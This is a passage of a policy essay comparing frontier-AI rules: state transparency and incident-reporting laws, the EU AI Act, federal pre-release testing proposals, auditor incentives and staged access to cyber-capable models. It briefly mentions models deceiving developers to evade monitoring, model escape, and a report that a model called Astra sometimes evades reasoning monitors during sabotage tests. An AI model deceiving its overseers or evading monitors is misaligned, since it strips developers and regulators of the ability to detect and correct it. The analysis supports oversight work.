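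New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California does. The sponsor's press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, stresses that New York requires developers to describe their safety plans "in detail". How much that phrase adds to California's requirements will depend on enforcement.

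The clearer difference is that New York has created a dedicated regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and charges developers fees to fund it. DIGIT can make rules, including rules that require developers to publish more, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could probably require a record like the one above without a new statute.

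On 10 November, New York opened the portal where large developers must register by 1 January (Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026)). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). DIGIT's parent department has also set quarterly deadlines for summaries of risk from internal use (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)).

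Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template but delays the duty to publish a framework until 2028. The table compares the three state laws with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. Its description of the state laws comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
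|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office; summary published where needed |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
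| Yearly outside audit of compliance | No | No | Yes | No, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

CSIS sees an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark into law, but a weaker reason not to require reporting of the number of runs or the state of the safeguards, which readers will need whatever the test.

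### Incident reports

Developers use transparency reports to describe what they expected before release and incident reports to describe what went wrong. California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay the report by prolonging an internal investigation. In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

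The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

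Read literally, this definition doesn't require a developer to report the theft of its most dangerous model's weights until someone is hurt. By then the thief may have had the model for months. If an agent breaks into another company's network without injuring anyone or causing enormous damage, the incident would count only under the last category. The Hugging Face break-in may have been reportable only if the agent also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. New York and Illinois use much the same definition, so their shorter deadlines do little to close this gap.

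Employees can reveal some of the missing cases. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that they reasonably believe their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer with no safety duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

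The public will learn about incidents mainly through yearly state reports. California's are due from 1 January 2027 and New York's from January 2028, and both states must anonymise and aggregate the information. If companies report only two or three incidents in a year, the states may have little left to publish.

### Audits

Critics of SB 53 object most to its lack of checking. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten governance principles and concluded that it provides only "disclosure of intent", while the principles call for verified compliance.

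Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's response as a move to independent verification. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

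The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The developer can also restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets, which may make it harder for the auditor to support a critical finding.

A larger limitation is that the audit checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run each cyber test ten times with safeguards on. If the auditor confirms that it did, the developer passes, even though the tests show almost nothing about what the model could do without its safeguards. This kind of audit makes a good framework more credible but can't fix a poor one. It can also come late, since a developer may release a model just after one audit and replace it before the next.

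Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay to 2028 gives developers time to prepare. Auditors may need that time more than developers do. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because traditional auditors may lack AI safety expertise and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the law requires.

In November, New York launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026)). Reviewers who work for the state have less reason to please developers, and could assess whether a framework is good as well as whether the company followed it. The RAISE Act doesn't require an audit, so how much they achieve will depend on what access they get.

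### The European Union

Unlike the state laws, the EU's AI Act makes testing itself a duty. California requires a large developer to describe how it tests and to follow that description. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with "systemic risk", the legal term for the Act's upper level, to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents without undue delay.

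The Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework and, for each covered model, a report on the risks it assessed and its reasons for accepting them. The developer normally sends the report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. It publishes a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Compared with California's rules, this may give the regulator more information and the public less.

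The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt, a case California's definition leaves out. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

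The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to €600 million, whereas California can impose at most $1 million per violation. If such a company saved $5 million by skipping proper elicitation, a single California fine wouldn't cancel out the saving, although bad publicity or fines for several violations might. New York's legislature passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them in negotiations with the governor.

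### SB 53 after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, is the most substantial review so far of California's SB 53. It describes the dilemma that the law is meant to ease, which is that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence so that it can inform later policy. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned.

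The review is mainly a guide to implementation, and its summary includes no count of companies that kept or broke their commitments. It focuses on what California still has to settle, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They regard the law as a "critical first step" that should not be the last.

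The first two recommendations support the critics' case because they concern the "verify" half of the policy. SB 53 lets officials review incident reports and sue, but it doesn't provide for state testing of models or routine inspections of developers. The state's first yearly reports won't provide that verification either, since they will contain only anonymised information about incidents and whistleblowers. The first year of SB 53 has therefore shown that a state can require companies to publish, but not yet that companies follow what they publish.

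The review's writers know the subject firsthand, which is useful but also a reason for some care. One now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### What to withhold in biology

Publishing a more detailed record can be dangerous. If the record shows exactly where a model helped a novice in a biology test, an attacker can learn which model to use and for which step. Even a report without technical details may draw attention to a method that few people had considered.

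The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The levels sort information about a test by who may see it, and are separate from a model's capability tier.

The public would get the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. For a benchmark, the developer would also publish one example question, with details such as the name of a virus removed. Trusted experts, government agencies and other developers would see complete threat models, detailed methods and a fuller interpretation of the results. Training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model would be the most restricted, going only to those who need them to reduce the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, a government agency.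 Details of a weakness could go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

The experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they enhanced a model for testing. Many favored publishing them because a score means little without them, while others worried that this would show attackers how to do the same. The Forum suggests publishing the hours spent and the general technique, such as giving the model tools, and sharing the rest only with trusted experts. The entry in the invented record, which lists 60 hours of work on prompts and tools, would fit this compromise.

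How much a developer should publish can also depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and there is less sensitive information to reveal. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is sensible, but it means the public learns least about the most dangerous models, so somebody else has to see the evidence.

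California lets a developer redact its published documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years, but it doesn't have to send the original to the state. Starting in 2028, an auditor in Illinois will see the unredacted version, and in Europe the AI Office receives the developer's report directly.

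The Forum's proposal draws on discussions among companies that also have commercial secrets to protect, and it cites both misuse and proprietary concerns as reasons to keep training data private. Because the two concerns can overlap, a developer could hide a weak test by claiming that its details are biologically dangerous. Regulators should therefore require a separate reason for each redaction and have someone with biological expertise read a sample of the unredacted originals.

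## Higher tiers: outside testing before release

Developers can justify removing more from public reports when their models are more dangerous. An outside party therefore has to test models near or above a threshold themselves, preferably before release. The United States has a voluntary testing scheme limited to cyber, and members of Congress have proposed several compulsory ones. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing and what officials can do if the results are alarming.

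### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed the federal order on 2 June, after pulling an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American companies less competitive. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), agencies had until 1 August to set up a process with four steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, consults other security officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
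2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

The thirty days end when the model goes to the trusted partners. Some reports, such as The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describe the period as thirty days before release, but the public may wait longer. If the government gets a model on 1 March and the trusted partners get it on 31 March, everyone else might not get it until May.

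Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the NSA two days and still take part. Charnock and colleagues recommended at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, even for their lowest level of access, so the full thirty days would barely be enough.

The order bases its coverage on a model's cyber capability, regardless of what the model cost to train. But it has only one threshold, in that one field, so a model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside the scheme if it were poor at hacking.

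The order gives officials no new power to delay or block a model's release, so a developer could legally release a model even after an alarming test result. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing, permitting or preclearance for developing or releasing a model.

#### What the August framework added

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late July the White House had sent a draft of the framework to the leading laboratories for comment. Officials finished it by the deadline. The Next Web reports that it provides for tests of offensive cyber ability, government access for up to 30 days, protection against leaks and the choice of trusted partners. The order already contained most of this, so the main additions are probably the benchmarks and thresholds themselves.

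The government has classified those and has not published the framework. When it announced that the framework was complete, an official would not say how it would disclose results, which metrics would apply or when the scheme would start. Officials were still negotiating all three with the companies. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a particular model was covered or how it had scored.

Some testing before release had already begun. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government evaluations after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the framework made that kind of arrangement more formal.

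### Federal practice since October

The administration then turned to audits the companies arrange themselves. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

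The accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the accord as a turn away from the June order and towards what the president called "self-policing".

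On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested going somewhat further than the accord. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he raises the possibility of auditors reporting to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement.

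Members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to put minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The commitment to the December date is voluntary, so a company that misses it faces bad publicity but no fine.

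The companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor that starts work on 31 December may therefore have little to audit against, or may end up helping to write the standards it later applies.

Like the audit in Illinois, the accord's audit checks a company's controls rather than how dangerous a model is, and it is not tied to any particular release. It therefore cannot replace the NSA's tests under the June order, which measure what an individual model can do before it reaches anyone else.

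### Whether the government already approves releases

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer, that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. The published rules do not support this. The June order rules out preclearance, the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and none of the commitments announced on 3 December involves government approval of a model.

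The events of June come closer to their description. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that the company had to withdraw both models from the public. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

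Anthropic's models were already public when the government acted, and OpenAI received a request, so neither case was an approval procedure. Still, any developer that watched a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks has good reason to get officials' agreement before a release. The government therefore seems to have an informal veto, which it has used against one company and whose legal basis is disputed. Such a veto is weaker than requiring approval for every release, and harder for developers to predict.

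### The proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a statute. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, and MeriTalk describes its main provisions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

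On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the Act as a set of binding rules with civil penalties. A discussion draft followed in early December. The SAFE AI Act is separate from Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act of July, which would set up a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary incident-reporting system. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

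Anthropic's draft bill has no sponsor. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* bases its account on a Politico report, and Baker Botts summarises the same terms. The table compares this draft with the four congressional proposals. The trigger and time limit listed for the FRONTIER Act come from the July version, as described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on an online forum.

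| Proposal | Trigger for review | Tester | Time limit | Power to block | Effect on state law | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or release after substantial modification | NSA | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations, but may go ahead if the government misses its deadline | No provision reported | MeriTalk |
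| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developer's size and AI spending | Independent verifiers | Yearly audit | Government can block dangerous models | Overrides only weaker state laws | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers | None reported | No release without approval | Keeps stronger state laws | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or public deployment of a frontier model | Government evaluators inside the company | None reported | Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stronger state laws | Hashim and colleagues |
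| Anthropic's draft | Periodic review of covered developers and their models | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | 72 hours to report an imminent risk once the assessment ends | Commerce Department must ask a federal judge | Overrides some state laws | Baker Botts |

The SAFE AI Act gives the government the most power. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, so its verifiers have more freedom to decide what counts as adequate.

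Anthropic's draft has the narrowest blocking power. The government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

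The word "imminent" could make this power hard to use before a release. In the earlier pathogen example, a model led to one extra successful attack every five years on average. A judge might not call that danger imminent, however serious, when nobody could say who would attack or when. The American AI Security Act avoids this problem because the NSA would look for dangerous capabilities without having to predict a particular disaster. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the FRONTIER Act, raised a similar concern about that bill in its July statement, which asked for tools to make companies close gaps early, rather than "only once a catastrophe is imminent".

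The proposals have changed most on state law. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. Their first draft, in June, would have overridden state rules on developing models for three years. The July bill would override only new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's November version keeps any state law that protects people more.

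Anthropic's draft is closer to the July position and would override some state laws in the same three areas, probably including Illinois's yearly audit requirement. A federal minimum would leave that requirement in place, but a developer could then face federal and state reviews of the same model under different definitions.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, a bill would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act and the American AI Security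 Act each have one Republican lead sponsor.

### Graded and uniform duties

None of the five proposals, as their sponsors and the press have described them, sets out capability tiers with heavier testing at each level. The American AI Security Act would send every covered model to the NSA for the same review. The MONITOR Act would require approval for every covered model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test each frontier model before deployment, although the federal standards could later include tiers. In these three bills, a model's capability affects whether officials allow its release, but not how much testing it gets.

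The FRONTIER Act grades its duties by how much the developer spends. In the July version, the higher classes are based on AI development spending over 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A company that spends heavily on fairly harmless models would therefore have more duties than one that spends less but has a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft applies the same duties to all covered developers and uses a model's danger only as the condition for going to court. Of these schemes, only the voluntary June order uses a capability threshold to decide which models get tested.

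Uniform review is simpler to write into law, but it can overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose the NSA has three teams, each needing 45 days for a full review, and developers submit 40 new or modified models a year. The teams could complete about 24 reviews a year (3 × 365 ÷ 45). Under the American AI Security Act, developers could release the other 16 models once the government missed its deadline.

If the teams instead spent 3 days screening each model and fully reviewed only the 10 that looked dangerous, they would need 40 × 3 + 10 × 45 = 570 team-days. That is about half of the 1,095 available, which would leave time to repeat doubtful tests. The Commerce Department could, and probably should, write this screening stage into its regulations under the act.

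### Voluntary, mandatory or licensed review

Under voluntary review, the developer decides whether to submit a model and whether to release it. Under mandatory review, the developer must submit the model, and officials may or may not have power over its release. Under licensing, the developer can't release the model until officials approve it.

The main argument for voluntary review is that it can start quickly. Under the June order, officials produced a framework in 60 days, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, its main duties would begin in September 2028, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. However, officials finished the framework without settling a start date for the voluntary scheme, so its lead is smaller than these dates suggest.

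Its critics doubt that voluntary review will work when it matters. A month before Trump signed the order, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff describes a collective action problem in which a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its competitors. Companies have cooperated so far, but perhaps partly because they fear a stricter law or another round of export controls.

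Mandatory review deals with this by holding competitors to the same rule. A fairly pure example is the 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above the bill's compute threshold would have to put their models through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. They would hand over code, training data and weights on request, and face daily fines if they refused. Its stated purpose, in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress evidence for later rules. Officials would learn a great deal about dangerous models from a programme like this, but they would need a further power to stop one.

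Licensing goes furthest, and OpenAI advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. The MONITOR Act would license individual models, while Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well, under a framework resembling national bank charters. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter and reapprove it every ten years, and that each high-risk system would need federal approval before release. The company charter fits graduated testing badly because a company's market value is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are.

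Licensing protects the public best when officials are unsure, since a model stays unreleased until someone decides it is safe enough. But safety is hard to prove. A model that fails at ten simulated attacks in a row may still succeed in a quarter of future attempts, so a licensing authority with no fixed standard of evidence could refuse almost any strong model. It makes sense to require approval only for models that cross a high capability threshold, and to require testing without approval for those near it.

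#### Delay

Review delays a useful model for people who would benefit from it, including those who defend networks. If a model stays competitive for six months, its developer loses a third of that time to a 60-day review that starts when the model is finished. The developer loses less time if testers start on a late version while it is still doing its own work. The June order allows for this by letting developers consult officials about unfinished models. Developers also lose less to competitors when all of them face the same wait.

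The American AI Security Act limits the delay by permitting release when the government misses its deadline. This protects developers from officials who are slow to process an application, and gives the NSA a reason to hire enough staff. But it also lets a developer release a dangerous model if the government runs out of time. A developer might even gain by waiting until the last week before the deadline to hand over important information.

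The deadline should therefore run only from the day the developer has supplied everything the testers need. The default if officials don't respond by the deadline could also depend on the screening results. If screening turned up little, the developer should be allowed to release the model. If it turned up signs of a serious cyber or biological capability, officials should be able to get a short extension from a court by showing what they had found so far.

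#### Secret criteria

Officials have good reasons to keep test tasks and detailed results secret. But when the threshold is secret too, developers cannot plan for it, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply it equally. The Next Web observes that people are asked to trust both the laboratories and the government when they say the checks are real.

Only some of the secrecy is necessary. The government could publish a description of the threshold, such as the ability to take over a defended company network without human help, and classify the tasks used to test for it. The June order already lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. Members of the congressional intelligence committees, who can read classified material, could check whether similar scores led to similar decisions.

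#### Too few qualified testers

Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The government is also short of people. Hatheway notes that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The head of CAISI resigned after three months, according to The Next Web.

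The SAFE AI Act would need the most government staff. A team of ten inside each of the accord's six signatories would take 60 people, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that the field probably had only a few hundred full-time specialists. Government pay makes it hard to recruit specialists, although the chance to see every leading company's unreleased models might attract some.

Supporters of independent verifiers expect a market to produce the missing experts. Fathom argues that competing organisations would improve their methods faster than a law could. This is plausible, since developers' fees could pay salaries that the government cannot match. But Fathom developed and promotes this model, and there is little experience of it in AI. New firms might also compete by being quick and undemanding. A mixed system seems more realistic for the next few years. Government testers with clearances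 would handle the classified cyber and biological work, and independent organisations would do the screening and check the company's controls. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's framework also provides for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and would make developers give them the access they need.

#### Political misuse

A government that can block a model can use that power to punish its developer. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows why this worries people. The administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February, and members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls. Models that can find and exploit software flaws raise real security concerns, so these events don't prove that officials acted for political reasons. But without public criteria, nobody outside the government could rule out a political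 motive.

Opponents of regulation see this as a reason not to create new powers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set conditions for any intervention, including that it should not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. But the government suspended Anthropic's models without any testing statute, so doing nothing leaves that power in place. A law could require written reasons, set a deadline, and give the developer a quick appeal.

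Anthropic's draft goes further by requiring a judge's order and excluding all other agencies. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule after what happened in June, but the protection would cover its competitors too. The main drawback is delay, since a court might need days to decide on a model that was already helping attackers. Officials could instead be allowed to suspend a model for, say, 72 hours before needing a judge's approval to continue.

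Jayapal's charters would be more exposed to politics, because every large AI company would depend on a vote in Congress, where members could bargain over matters unrelated to safety.

#### When developers pay their auditors

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Anthropic's draft and Illinois's law both bar fees that depend on the result, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again.

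The July version of the FRONTIER Act addresses this by licensing verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Whether this works depends on how likely the government is to catch a lenient report. In an invented example, an auditor expects to earn $25 million from a developer over five years and has a 40% chance of losing the contract if it writes an honest, critical report. That report therefore costs it $10 million on average. A lenient report could cost the auditor its licence and, with it, $60 million of business. If the government catches one lenient report in ten, leniency costs $6 million on average and is still cheaper than honesty. If it catches one in five, leniency costs $12 million on average, which is more than honesty costs.

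Revocation therefore depends on officials repeating some of the tests, because they cannot wait for a disaster to expose a bad audit. The government could also choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers, which would remove most of the pressure to please a client. According to a July Bloomberg report cited by Lau and colleagues, the White House was considering an option in between, a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the body through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision. Such a body could pool the companies' money and expertise, but the largest developers might have too much say over the tests.

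Government testers have conflicts of interest, too. The NSA gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign networks, so it may want early access to a model for the same abilities that make the model dangerous. If it found a serious software flaw during a test, it might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it. A second agency with a defensive role, such as CAISI or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, should therefore see the results and take part in the decision.

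## Highest tiers: staged access to cyber and biological capability

Knowing that a model is dangerous leaves open who should be able to use it. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also help the hospital's staff find the network's weaknesses. Staged access gives the model to a small vetted group first, with the aim of helping the staff before attackers can use it.

Developers can stage access in several ways. The strictest is to give the whole model to a few organisations and no one else. In a paired release, the public gets a version that refuses dangerous requests, and vetted users get the same model with fewer safeguards. Developers can also delay the release for everyone while they improve the safeguards.

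Since August 2026, Anthropic has also offered some customers the results of a model's work without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers can have Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model for an attack.

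### How staged access works

The developer first chooses who gets access. When Anthropic enlarged its programme for Mythos Preview in June, it mostly picked organisations whose software or services many others depend on. For most of its partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This rule is sensible because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

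Applicants have to prove who they are and what they do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since 6 October. The upper two allow penetration testing, which is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, finding and confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
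| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also background checks and proof of experience in security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

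Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. One way for a testing firm to qualify for Red Team Access is to have a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. These checks establish identity and experience, but a skilled person with a clean record may still intend harm, so the developer also has to limit and monitor what approved users do.

At every access level, Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, and work for clients needs separate permission. The biology safeguards stay on for everyone in the programme.

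The level of access can greatly affect what a user gets. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue and Red. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not its trained refusals, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. Given a set of requests for advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. Blue access therefore made little difference for this kind of work, though it may help much more with everyday defence.

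After granting access, developers monitor users. Anthropic by default keeps approved users' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk. It also runs monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade these monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

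#### Conditions for letting more people in

The developer should state in advance what it must show before it widens access. Companies have handled this step worst. In April Anthropic said it first needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would expand access to Astra's cyber abilities once it was confident the model had "the right calibration". Neither condition includes a number, so outsiders can't check whether the company met it.

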